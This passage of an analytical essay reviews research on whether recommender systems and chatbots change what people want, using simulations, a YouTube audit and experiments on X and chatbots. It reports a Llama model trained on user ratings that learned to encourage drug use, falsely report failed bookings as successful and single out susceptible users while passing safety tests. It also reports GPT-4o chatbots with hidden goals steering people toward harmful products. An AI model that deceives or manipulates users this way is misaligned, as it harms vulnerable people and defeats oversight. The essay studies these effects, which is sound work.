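In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a recommender makes 30 recommendations to a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Each user has a probability of clicking on each source. For a "strong left" user, these start at 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. The researchers also built in a polarising effect, loosely based on research into social media. Whenever a left-wing user sees a right-wing article, their probability of clicking on left-wing articles rises, on average, up to a limit of 0.75. The same happens in reverse for right-wing users.

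The researchers trained the recommender on five types of user with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation, and then ran it 10,000 times on each type. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session showing left-wing and centrist articles, which revealed the user's type. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing articles, each of which initially reduced the expected clicks from a strongly left-wing user by about 0.3. In the second half it returned to left-wing articles, which the user was now more likely to click. It did the opposite with right-wing users. Centrists could not be polarised in the simulation, so it showed them articles that matched their existing tastes. The pattern also appeared with types of user that the recommender had not been trained on.

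The tampering barely increased the recommender's reward. A crude alternative that recommended at random for the first ten steps, then kept to whichever source had done best, earned similar rewards. Yet training repeatedly produced the polarising strategy. A company could therefore end up with such a system even where a harmless one would have served its business about as well. However, Kasirzadeh and Evans used a form of Q-learning that provably approaches the best policy, and the versions that large platforms would need lack that guarantee.

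The 2022 simulations by Carroll and colleagues compare a recommender that plans over a long horizon with one that looks one step ahead. The simulated users drift towards preferences that they expect the recommender to satisfy. Users whose preferences fall in either of two regions of the possible range also choose less randomly, so a recommender can get more engagement from them. The long-horizon system drove users strongly towards one of these regions and achieved an engagement score of 7.49, against 5.71 for the short-horizon system. But judged by users' initial preferences, the items they chose under the long-horizon system were worth −0.08 in total, compared with 1.99 under the short-horizon system.

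The short-horizon system moved users in the same direction but less far, which fits the argument that a short horizon does not prevent influence. The researchers say they chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive, so the size of the difference cannot be used to predict what happens on a real platform.

In both simulations, influencing users was a means to more engagement. An operator could also reward the influence directly. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022) simulates a political feed in which some systems are rewarded for polarising users and others for depolarising them. Each user has a position between −1 (left) and 1 (right). In the basic rule, an article less than one unit away draws the user towards it, and an article further away pushes the user away from it. With a rule like this, a system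 can move someone to the right with mildly right-wing articles or, if the person already leans right, with far-left ones. Sparr presents the work as a warning about what may become feasible and does not suggest that platforms are doing it.

### Language models trained on users' approval

Developers can train a chatbot on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give its replies. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of this training on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated the replies. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the chatbot towards replies with good ratings and away from those with bad ones, then repeated the process with the new version.

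The experiments used four kinds of conversation. In one, users talked to a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drugs or violence, and gave it good ratings when it encouraged them. In another, the chatbot tried to book a ticket with a tool that failed, but the user could not see the failure. In the third, users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, and in the fourth, they asked political questions that revealed their own opinions. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. The chatbot encouraged drug use, claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, left out the drawbacks of harmful choices and agreed with extreme political views. The same kind of training also worsened the behaviour of Gemma-2 models, the largest of which was more than three times the size of the Llama model.

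These results assume that every user rewards bad behaviour. For the therapy conversations, the researchers therefore made most users give good ratings only to sound advice. Even when just 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged them, while still giving the others appropriate advice. In the main version, the descriptions suggested that the susceptible users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The effect persisted when the researchers removed that hint and left other differences for the model to pick up. The model learned to treat the two groups differently without being told to look for vulnerable people, because doing so earned the best ratings from both.

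This makes the behaviour hard to detect. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the model trained with 2 per cent susceptible users scored the same as the original. Adding safety examples did little to prevent the harm, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. The researchers also tried having another language model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. In the booking conversations, the chatbot then stopped lying about the failure but learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

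Much of this is not a change in preferences. The therapy users already wanted encouragement, and someone who wrongly thinks she has a plane ticket has a false belief rather than a new preference. The conversations about trying something harmful come closest, because those users were undecided at first and the chatbot made them much more likely to go ahead. But the researchers had arranged for users who went ahead to enjoy the experience and give better ratings afterwards, which the researchers themselves call unrealistic. The experiment is better evidence that training on approval can lead a chatbot to single out susceptible users than that it changes what those users want.

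This evidence also comes from conversations of only one or two steps. Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten steps, but the training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly. They expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for long-horizon training improve.

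## Telling changed tastes from mistaken beliefs and triggered impulses

A record of accepted offers does not show whether anyone's preferences changed. If Ana's preferences had changed, her log for the week would look the way it does, but mistaken beliefs or triggered impulses would produce the same log without changing her tastes.

Perhaps Ana only ever wants a good story. On Monday she doubts that the service has one worth a whole evening. On Tuesday she tries the first episode of a series, finds it gripping and concludes that the rest will be as good, so from Wednesday she watches nothing else. In fact the series is poor, but its faults only become clear after a dozen episodes.

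Or perhaps she knows what the series is like and would still rather read. Every evening she means to stop after one episode, but the next one starts before she has found the remote, and she goes to bed annoyed with herself.

If the series misled Ana, she can complain that the service profited from a mistake it could foresee, and better information is the obvious remedy. If she acted on impulse, information would help her little. She can complain that the service kept getting past her own judgement, and she needs help sticking to that judgement, such as a time limit she sets herself. If her tastes have changed, she is not mistaken about anything and does not wish she had stopped, so a time limit imposed on Friday would only keep her from what she now wants. Any complaint must then be about the change itself, and Ana as she was on Monday has the most reason to make it.

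### Products that look good for a while

In *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2025) model a platform that profits from mistaken beliefs. Each of its products is worth either 1 (good) or 0 (bad) to the user, who can't observe this value directly. Bad products eventually show signs of being bad, which good products never do. But some bad products are "glossy", meaning they show no such signs for a time. One of the paper's examples is mobile games such as Candy Crush, which attract players with polished graphics and often let them win early on. Gloss wears off at a rate ρ, so it lasts longer when ρ is smaller.

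At each moment the platform offers one product at a price. The user knows that glossy products exist and revises her beliefs correctly as she goes along. If she thinks a product is good with probability μ, she will pay at most μ, and the platform charges exactly that. She therefore expects to break even, though she actually gains 1 − μ if the product is good and loses μ if it is bad.

Suppose Ana pays by the episode for a series that she thinks is equally likely to be good or bad, and she knows that half of all bad series are glossy. She starts with a 1/2 chance that it is good, a 1/4 chance that it is bad and glossy, and a 1/4 chance that it is plainly bad. After many episodes without bad news, she can almost rule out that it is plainly bad. If gloss lasts a very long time, the other two possibilities stay in a ratio of two to one, so she now thinks the series is good with probability 2/3,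 and the price has risen from 0.50 to 0.67.

Ana's reasoning contains no error. But the platform can use data on similar viewers to predict which series will look good to her for a while. Only bad series are glossy in this model, so the platform can infer that hers is worth nothing.

Suppose the platform also has another series that Ana thinks is as likely to be good as bad, and the platform can tell from its data that this one is not glossy. That rules out one of the two ways of being bad, so the series is good with probability 2/3, and Ana would do better to watch it. But if gloss lasts long enough, the platform earns more from the glossy series, because no bad news arrives while its price climbs. The other series has a one-in-three chance of being plainly bad, in which case bad news will soon arrive and nobody will pay for it.

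When gloss wears off quickly, the platform instead gains by steering Ana away from the glossy series, which is sure to disappoint her soon, and towards the other, which may keep her paying indefinitely. She then benefits from what the platform knows. Acemoglu and colleagues compare this platform with one that knows no more than the user and offers whatever she currently thinks best. They prove that the platform's extra knowledge raises users' expected welfare if gloss is short-lived enough and lowers it if gloss is long-lived enough. Profits rise in both cases, so a company can't tell from its earnings whether it is helping or manipulating people. With long-lived gloss, a bigger catalogue can leave users worse off, because it is more likely to include a glossy product that the user will accept.

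These results depend on users not realising that the platform can predict gloss, and so inferring nothing from what it offers. Acemoglu and colleagues consider this realistic, since most people don't know how much platforms can learn from their data. If users did realise it, they might take any offer other than the product they currently rate highest as a sign of manipulation, and the platform then couldn't use its predictions at all. That would protect Ana from long-lasting gloss, but also stop the service from steering her away from a series that was about to disappoint her.

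Understanding the system does not always make users safer, either. Boleslavsky, Jungbauer and Shadmehr (2026), in *Algorithm Transparency and Search Manipulation*, model a platform that earns more from one of two products and decides which one a customer sees first. If customers don't know how it decides, the platform would like to show everyone the profitable product first, so its position tells them nothing. If they do know, the platform can choose a rule that makes the position informative in a way that helps its sales. Customers moderately hopeful about the profitable product gain, because seeing it first becomes a sign that it suits them. For more doubtful customers, the platform's best rule makes first place a bad sign, which encourages them to keep looking. People who have no time to look further, and buy whatever comes first, end up worse off than if the rule had stayed secret.

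### Content that is hard to stop watching

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, built the model in which some content is like junk food and some like salad. They describe the user as having an impulsive system and a reflective system, and treat the reflective preferences as what the user really wants. Each item in a feed triggers the impulsive system with probability p, which they call the item's moreishness. When that happens, the user goes straight to the next item without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, the user decides reflectively whether to continue. After each item, the user's reflective interest in seeing more continues with probability q. While that interest lasts, an item is worth v on average. Viewing any item means giving up W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing.

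A visit therefore has two phases. The user first watches as much as she wants, which is 1/(1 − q) items on average, and gains v − W from each. She may then stay because the content has hooked her, for another p/(1 − p) items on average, and lose W on each. Adding the phases gives:

expected value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Suppose an item is worth 3 and costs 1, and q is ½, so that the user wants two items on average. As the content becomes more moreish, her visits change like this:

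| Chance that an item hooks her (p) | Items watched | Value of the visit to her |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| above 0.8 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

Users can predict through their reflective system how a visit will go, so they stop opening the app once they expect a visit's drawbacks to outweigh its benefits. If a platform kept making its content harder to stop watching, viewing would triple and then suddenly collapse, with the peak at exactly the point where the benefits and drawbacks of a visit are equal.

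The platform can't tell from the length of a visit whether this is happening. Visits would also grow from two items to three if p stayed at 0 and the user wanted to watch three (q = ⅔). The value of a visit would then rise from 4 to 6 instead of falling to 3, but the platform would record three items either way. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform wants its users to be happy but can observe only their engagement, so a company could make this mistake without putting profit ahead of its users.

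Engagement and value can also diverge for a reason unrelated to impulse. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the content that maximises engagement is not the best for the user, then either it is more moreish or it holds her interest for longer while giving her less value per item. An example of the second case is a long series of instructional videos when one short video would have been enough. Moreish content is not always bad, however. If the more moreish items are also more valuable to users, a moderate amount of moreishness can leave them better off.

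In this model the user's tastes are fixed, and she watches more only because the platform has changed what it shows her. But impulses can also grow with experience. *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2004) argues that using an addictive substance makes people more sensitive to the cues that trigger further use, and that this use is often a mistake. If video works at all like this, Ana could accept more videos each evening without coming to value them more.

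It is debatable whether the reflective system should always take priority. Someone who plans an educational evening but ends up laughing at a silly film may be glad the plan failed. In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024) leave open what people's real aims are. They assume only that people give these aims more weight when rating an item than when choosing one, so comparing ratings with choices can help separate an item's lasting value from its immediate appeal. They also show why recommending worthy things is a poor way to counter impulse. One of them ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* as a first rental DVD and returned it unwatched four months later. Users offered only such films will turn to something more tempting elsewhere. It may be best to recommend nothing to a student who should be revising.

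An impulse can also start a real preference shift. If Ana rates video at 2 and reading at 5 but watches video all Monday evening on impulse, she will be used to it by Tuesday and rate video at 6 and reading at 3.

### Three checks and what they can miss

To find out which process is at work, someone has to change Ana's situation and see whether her choice changes too. If only one process were at work and each check did its job perfectly, the results would be:

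| | Her tastes changed | She is mistaken about the series | She acts on impulse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell her the truth about the series | Keeps watching | Stops | Keeps watching |
| Make her wait, or choose in advance | Still chooses video | Still chooses video | Chooses to read |
| Take away the recommendations | Looks for video herself | Looks for it until she learns better | Goes back to reading |

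Information can fail to correct even a simple mistake, because Ana may not read or believe it. In *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* (2023), an earlier version of their paper, Acemoglu and colleagues write that it is unclear whether telling users about manipulation would change their behaviour much. Information can also appear to work when a viewer who was watching on impulse leaves only because the on-screen message interrupted them. Showing some users an equally intrusive message with no useful information would help rule this out.

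If Ana learns the truth and carries on, her tastes may not have changed. Bernheim and Rangel (2005), in *From neuroscience to public policy*, report that addicts sometimes describe taking a drug as a mistake while they are taking it. Successful therapies teach them to avoid or manage the cues, without giving them new information.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest adding delay by putting breaks into a feed. People who still want to watch will carry on after a break, so if many leave at that point, the content is probably moreish. Autoplay allows the opposite test. If switching it on raises viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, gossip is probably the more moreish of the two.

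But a break may be too short, or the same cue may be waiting when it ends. A break is also a nuisance, which may outweigh a weak preference. On Wednesday Ana prefers a full evening of video to a mixed one by a single point, so a delay that bothers her by more than a point will put her off even though her preference is real. She might also refuse something she wants in order to train the algorithm, a strategy that *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) analyses. Asking her to choose in advance avoids the nuisance, but the advance choice could be the mistaken one. If at breakfast she chooses reading for the evening and at night she chooses video, she may have forgotten in the morning how tired she would be.

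The result of a removal test depends on what is removed. If the service drops its recommendations but keeps its library, Ana will look for video herself, because she is used to it. If she loses the whole service for an evening and reads instead, she will be used to reading by the next day and will refuse video, as she did on Monday. Her preferences had changed, but the test changed them back, so the result looks just like an impulse that faded once the cue was gone.

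Removing the recommendations can also lead an observer to mistake a triggered impulse for a settled taste, because other cues remain. The sofa, the phone or the time of day may still set off the old impulse. American soldiers who were addicted to heroin or opium at the end of the Vietnam War relapsed much less often than other young male addicts of the period. Bernheim and Rangel think this may be because the soldiers met fewer reminders of the drug at home. If they had stayed among those reminders, more of them might have kept using the drug, and an observer could have mistaken this for a settled taste.

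Even when a change in taste lasts, the system may not have caused it, since Ana might have drifted from books to video anyway. To estimate how tastes would have changed without the system, researchers need a comparison group, preferably one chosen at random. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes an experiment of this kind on social media use, with one treatment designed to detect habit and another to detect self-control problems.

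## How far experiments show that systems change what people want

Some studies of feeds and chatbots record what a system offers, while others record what people choose or what opinions they report afterwards. Very few check whether people still want something different after the system is removed. Ana was offered a whole evening of video on Monday but refused it, so a record of offers wouldn't show what she wanted. A record of her choices might not show it either, because she may have watched all Wednesday evening by mistake or on impulse. The best evidence that her wants had changed would be what she looked for on evenings when the service suggested nothing.

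### An audit of what YouTube recommends

*Technologically scaffolded atypical cognition*, by Alfano, Ebrahimi Fard and colleagues, reports a test of what they call technological seduction. In August and September 2019, they used a program to follow YouTube's recommendations and see whether harmless-looking interests lead, one suggestion after another, to conspiracy theories. They chose six topics, including fitness, firearms, tiny houses and "gurus" such as Jordan Peterson and Ben Shapiro, and wrote five search terms for each. For each search, the program collected the top five results, then the top five recommendations for each of those, and so on for five levels. This gave 3,905 entries per search (5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125), many of them repeats.

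Three coders then rated the 100 most recommended videos on each topic. Of the guru videos still online, 47.5 per cent contained a conspiracy claim, counting even the mild claim that powerful forces were trying to influence the subject. The figure was 11.5 per cent for natural foods, 9.6 per cent for firearms and 3 per cent for tiny houses. The order was close to the one the team had registered in advance.

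No human viewer took part. The program always follows the top recommendations, so on Ana's service it would have accepted the evening of video on Monday. Alfano and colleagues say they have shown that a path exists, and they leave the question of how many people take it to later research. They had no neutral way of choosing videos to compare with YouTube's, so they can't say that YouTube promotes conspiracy theories more than some other system would. The audit also gives only mixed support to the idea of a gradual descent. Severe conspiracy theories from several topics appeared at the first level, but at deeper levels they all came from a single topic.

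### Choosing from a slanted menu

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how recommendations affect people by building an imitation of YouTube with real videos and real recommendations. In three of their four studies, each with about 2,500 Americans, people saw a first video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more, each from a set of four recommendations. For some people, two of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just seen, and for others three did. The average session lasted 23 minutes. The researchers measured opinions about a week beforehand and again immediately afterwards, on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

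The slanted menus raised the liberal share of the videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered it for conservatives by 12. But people picking at random from those menus would also have moved by about 12 points, so the change in viewing was no bigger than the change in the menus alone would produce. These results don't suggest that people came to want more of one side. In every group, people chose their own side 4 to 5 points more often than chance would predict, but they seem to have had that preference before the experiment.

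Opinions hardly changed, with two exceptions in the third study. The slanted menu made conservatives 0.03 more conservative, and it made moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 more conservative. The three studies were large enough to reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04, so they would have detected a sizeable average effect. The first video, which the researchers assigned, changed moderates' opinions more than the slant of the later menus did.

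In the fourth study, Liu and colleagues again found no substantial shift in opinions, even with a stronger slant. They took away people's choice of videos and gave them sequences about the minimum wage, some of which grew steadily more extreme.

The 23-minute session may have been too short to produce an effect. Liu and colleagues reply that the median exposure in comparable experiments published by the same journal over ten years was 101 seconds, and that many of those experiments found strong effects. This is a fair answer to anyone who expects a single session to radicalise people, but it is less convincing for recommender systems in general, because showing someone a persuasive video is a very different treatment from changing one item in a menu of four. Both groups in Liu and colleagues' experiment could watch videos from both sides. The researchers do not rule out effects from years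 of viewing, or on a small number of susceptible people.

They also checked the transcripts of the real recommendations they had collected and found that extreme videos led to slightly more moderate ones. This seems at odds with the idea that recommendations lead viewers to increasingly extreme videos, though Alfano and colleagues had studied other topics two years earlier and counted conspiracy claims. Liu and colleagues cite another audit, by Hosseinmardi and colleagues, in which automated accounts began with the viewing histories of real users. When an account switched to moderate content, YouTube's recommendations soon stopped reflecting its extremist history, but a real viewer's tastes may not change as quickly.

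### Turning X's feed on and off

The strongest evidence that a commercial feed changes opinions comes from *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), which reports an experiment run in the summer of 2023 without the company's help. X users could then choose between the algorithmic feed and a chronological one showing only accounts they followed. The researchers randomly assigned active American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The study was completed by 4,965 people. About three-quarters of them had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand and the rest the chronological one, so the experiment tested the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off.

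| | Switching on, compared with staying chronological | Switching off, compared with staying algorithmic |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | no detectable effect |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | no detectable effect |
| All policy and news opinions combined | +0.12 | no detectable effect |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | no detectable effect | no detectable effect |

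The numbers are standard deviations, a measure of how widely people differ, and an effect of 0.12 is small. Among those who switched the algorithm on, 42.5 per cent of the priorities they named were ones that Republicans tend to stress, such as crime and immigration, compared with 37.8 per cent among those who stayed on the chronological feed. This result is the closest to a preference shift because participants were ranking issues by how much they mattered, whereas an opinion about the war in Ukraine depends more on what a person believes the facts are.

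Gauthier and colleagues conclude that the algorithm has persistent effects, since turning it off did not undo them. But they did not test persistence directly, which would have meant switching the algorithm on for some people, switching it off again and measuring their opinions some weeks later. The people who switched it off had already been using the algorithmic feed for an unknown time. Their opinions may have stayed the same because the algorithm had changed them and the change lasted, because it had never affected these users much, or because seven weeks were too few for the effect to fade. People who had deliberately chosen a chronological feed may also react differently. The contrast remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and other recorded characteristics, but they acknowledge that they couldn't adjust for traits such as a desire for control.

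The evidence suggests that an algorithm's effect could last through the accounts people follow. People who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. Those feeds contained about 60 per cent more posts by conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had never switched. Users who turned the algorithm off went on following much the same accounts as before.

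So part of what lasts may be the list of accounts a user subscribes to. Suppose Ana's service had persuaded her to subscribe to twenty channels in March and then stopped recommending anything. In June she might still be watching a great deal because the channels were sending her notifications, and she might go back to her books within a week of cancelling the subscriptions. From her point of view this is a lasting influence, and it would be reasonable to hold the service responsible for it, but it isn't the same as a lasting change in what she wants.

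The X experiment also helps to explain an earlier null result. During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta moved Facebook and Instagram users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one and found no effect on their political attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues also found no effect when they made this switch on X, but they did find one when they moved users from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one, which the Meta researchers did not test. Experiments that take people off a platform also stop them seeing posts from the accounts they follow, and one in 2018 found that leaving Facebook reduced political polarisation.

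### Conversations that change a decision

Most trials of persuasive chatbots compare what people think before and after a conversation. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the conversations moved opinions on policy issues by about 12 percentage points, and each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.8 points. Estimates of what personalisation adds range from roughly nothing to about 3 points. These effects are substantial for a few minutes of typing, but the trials measured agreement with a statement rather than what people want.

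A conversation can change what people choose without changing what they want. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) designed a game that separates the two. A persuader tries to get another player to pick proposal A out of three. Each proposal affects three things the player may care about, which makes nine facts, and the player doesn't know four of them. Given what she knows at the start, she prefers C. If she knew everything, she would prefer B. But if the persuader tells her two particular facts and withholds the other two, she prefers A, even though her values haven't changed.

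In the first experiment, OpenAI's model o3 played against a program that responded only to relevant facts. o3 did very well when it could see what the program knew and valued, but no better than chance when it had to find out by asking. It did better against people. In the last experiment, where the targets had their own opinions, o3 changed more minds than human persuaders did, and the difference was significant when the persuaders could see some of the target's survey answers. Moore and colleagues think o3 relied more on rhetoric than on working out what each person had in mind.

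*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chatbots could steer people toward harmful options. Its 233 participants faced either three shopping decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy, or three emotional problems, such as a quarrel with a close friend. Each had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful products included one that probably did not exist, one that cost more than the budget and one with a low entry price and a subscription. Participants rated the options from 1 to 10, talked to a chatbot for at least ten turns and rated them again. There were three kinds of chatbot, all running on GPT-4o. One had instructions to help, another had a hidden goal of steering the user to a particular harmful option, and the third had the same hidden goal and a list of manipulative tactics.

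| Share of cases in which people switched to a harmful option | Shopping | Emotional problems |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful chatbot | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Hidden goal | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Hidden goal and list of tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

The shopping figures in the paper's abstract are slightly different, at 62.3 per cent for the hidden goal and 35.8 per cent for the helpful chatbot. They would reduce the gap from 33 points to about 27, which is still large. The list of tactics added nothing to the share of harmful switches, so a company could get this result without expertise in psychology, just by instructing a chatbot to favour one product. Most participants found the manipulative chatbots helpful, although in the shopping group 13 per cent of those whose chatbot had only the hidden goal, and 29 per cent of those whose chatbot also had the tactics, remarked on signs of an ulterior motive.

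Sabour and colleagues describe these as shifts in preference, which they are in the everyday sense, but it is doubtful that they are in the sense used here. Participants judged which unbranded product suited an imaginary customer with a stated budget, rather than buying for themselves, and the chatbot was their main source of further information. Someone who comes to rate the subscription tracker highly after being told that it is the best value has probably acquired a false belief about trackers, but she still wants the same things from one. The emotional problems are less clear, because a person who warms to venting anger at a friend may have changed her mind about what works or about how she wants to treat people. The study ended with the second rating and a full explanation of the deception, so it doesn't show whether any of the changes would have lasted.

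Conversations can have lasting effects. In a 2024 experiment by Costello and colleagues, 2,190 people talked with GPT-4 about a conspiracy theory they believed, and GPT-4 was instructed to argue against it. After three exchanges their belief had fallen by 16.5 percentage points, and the effect was still there two months later. Most of this research follows people for a much shorter time. The experiment again measured a belief rather than a desire, and the change was largely a correction.

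### Wanting a chatbot more while liking it less

Psychologists distinguish liking something, the pleasure it gives, from wanting it, the drive to seek it out. The two usually go together, but people with an addiction can crave something they no longer enjoy much. Ana's ratings show a mild version of this, if her points mean the same in each row. She rates an evening of video at 7 when she is used to a mixed evening and at 6 when she is used to video, yet its lead over the mixed evening grows from one point to two. If researchers asked her only how much she enjoyed her evenings, her answers would suggest that she was coming to want the service less.

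Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) measured both in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They made five versions of the language model Llama-3.1-70B by adding or subtracting a fixed pattern in its internal activity. The warmest version joked, claimed to have feelings and tried to build a friendship, and the coldest was formal and distant. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

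At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale of 0 to 100. By the twentieth session the difference was 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones. Over the same month, the gap in wanting widened. When participants reported each week how sad they felt when the conversations ended, users of the warm versions scored 6 points higher on average, and their sadness grew faster. At the end of the month they were also more interested in seeking out AI companionship, by nearly 6 points after allowing for how interested they had been at the start. Among people who had only one conversation, the warm versions made no detectable difference a month later.

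This last measure concerned AI companionship in general, so it comes closer than anything in the studies of feeds to capturing a want that extends beyond the system that produced it. There are still reasons for caution. The sadness rose mainly in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access, so it may reflect the ending more than a slowly growing attachment. When given the chance to spend a little time saying goodbye to the chatbot, 44 per cent of people did so, at about the same rate for warm and cold versions. People also only stated an interest in future companionship, and Kirk and colleagues did not follow them up after the four weeks to see whether they acted on it.

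Because the comparison was with a deliberately cold chatbot, some of the 6 points could come from the cold versions putting people off AI companionship. People who had a single conversation are closer to a no-system baseline, and they reported less interest in future companionship than people who had a month of conversations. But the researchers did not assign people to those two groups at random.

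Users of the warm versions also shifted 14 points towards seeing the chatbot as a friend rather than a tool, and became about 5 points more inclined to think that AI systems really are conscious. If someone wants to talk to a chatbot because she now thinks it is conscious, her new desire rests partly on a factual belief that may be false.

Participants varied widely around these averages. Kirk and colleagues sorted them by whether their liking and wanting of the chatbot had risen or fallen. Both had risen for 45 per cent, while 23 per cent wanted the chatbot more but liked it less. Many of the second group would probably have shown the same pattern with a cold chatbot, because sadness at parting rose under every version. Warmth itself produced the pattern in one extra person in every 23. The difference was one extra person in every 11 when warm chatbots used for emotional conversations were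 compared with cold ones used to discuss politics.

Unexpectedly, moderately warm versions produced the most liking and attachment, while the warmest put people off. The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that models were becoming warmer, with the typical 2025 model slightly below the level of warmth that had the strongest effects. Giving the chatbot a memory of earlier conversations made almost no difference to liking or wanting, which is consistent with the small effects of personalisation on opinions.

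*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to three weeks with Replika or to a control activity, and measured the effect on their social lives and relationships. It treated the desire for social connection that people already had as a possible explanation for how much the chatbot affected them. Kirk and colleagues found that four weeks with a warm chatbot did not improve social or emotional health, so people's growing wish for more was not a response to feeling better.

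### Why the results conflict

The studies differ in so many ways at once that no single factor can explain why some found effects and others did not.

| | Contact with the system | What the researchers compared | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 23 minutes on average | Slanted and balanced menus | Straight afterwards |
| Gauthier and colleagues | About 7 weeks | Algorithmic and chronological feeds | While still on the assigned feed |
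| Sabour and colleagues | One chat per decision | Manipulative and helpful chatbots | Straight after each chat |
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | Warm and cold chatbots | End of the 4 weeks |

Duration is the obvious possible explanation for why some experiments found effects and others did not. The best evidence for it comes from Kirk and colleagues, who found effects on future demand after a month of conversations but none after a single one. The evidence from studies of feeds is weaker. Seven weeks on X changed opinions and 23 minutes on an imitation YouTube mostly did not, but the experiments also differed in platform, topic and comparison. Liu and colleagues mention a longer experiment on more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users. Its interventions led people to watch more balanced news but had no detectable effect on their attitudes.

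The outcome measured probably matters more. Choices change easily because they depend on the options offered, and opinions about current events change somewhat, but party loyalty did not change at all in the experiment on X. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that such identities may take much longer to shift than an experiment of several weeks allows. This is plausible, though the experiment can't distinguish a slow effect from none. Feelings about the other party did change in a study cited by Gauthier and colleagues, in which researchers used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down people's X feeds.

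The effects on X seem to have come almost entirely from Republicans and independents, with Democrats' views largely unchanged. An average can also conceal a strong effect on a few people. Suppose a feed moved 2 per cent of its users halfway along Liu and colleagues' opinion scale, a drastic change, and left everyone else's opinions unchanged. The average would move by 0.01, too little for any of their first three studies to detect reliably. This possibility is worth taking seriously because Williams and colleagues' simulated chatbot learned to treat just such a minority differently. That doesn't show that such a minority exists on YouTube, but a null average can't rule it out.

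### Why there is so little evidence about months and years

Long experiments are hard to run from outside a company. Of the 6,043 people who completed the first survey in the X experiment, 4,965 were left seven weeks later, and about 85 per cent of those said they had mostly kept to their assigned feed. Both figures would presumably be much lower after a year. The platform may also change its algorithm during the experiment without telling anyone. This problem is worse with chatbots, because the model being tested may be obsolete before the trial ends. Newer models have already overtaken GPT-4o, o3 and Llama-3.1.

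Researchers also have to avoid harming people, which limits what they can test. A proper test of whether a system can instil a lasting and unwelcome habit would involve trying to instil one in participants. Sabour and colleagues used imaginary purchases and excluded anyone with a reported physical or mental health condition, and Liu and colleagues avoided subjects such as white nationalism and vaccines. These were sensible decisions, but they excluded the people and topics that cause the most concern.

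It is also getting harder to find people whom these systems have not already influenced. Most of the X users had been on the algorithmic feed before the experiment began, and a third of Kirk and colleagues' participants had used AI for company or emotional support in the previous year. If the largest changes happen in the first few months of use, a trial that recruits experienced users will miss them, however long it lasts.

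Companies are better placed to study this. Facebook's two-year test of its quality filters and Twitter's long-running chronological group both lasted long enough for tastes to change. But the Facebook results concern how much people used the service. Researchers have also examined which political posts Twitter's algorithm promoted, and Gauthier and colleagues cite a study that found it favoured right-wing content before the company changed hands. Neither kind of result shows whether users came to want different things.

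## What seduction is and whether a recommender system can do it

Suppose a company showed, with a long and careful experiment, that its service had turned Ana from a reader into someone who prefers video. She might complain that the service had seduced her, and people do use the word this widely. LaChance Adams, in *Simone de Beauvoir and the Ethics of Seduction*, points out that politicians, advertisers and cult leaders seduce people, just as lovers do, and that the word comes from the Latin for "lead astray". But much of the philosophical work on seduction is about sex, and it is not obvious how much of it applies to a video service.

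### Changing a person's motives

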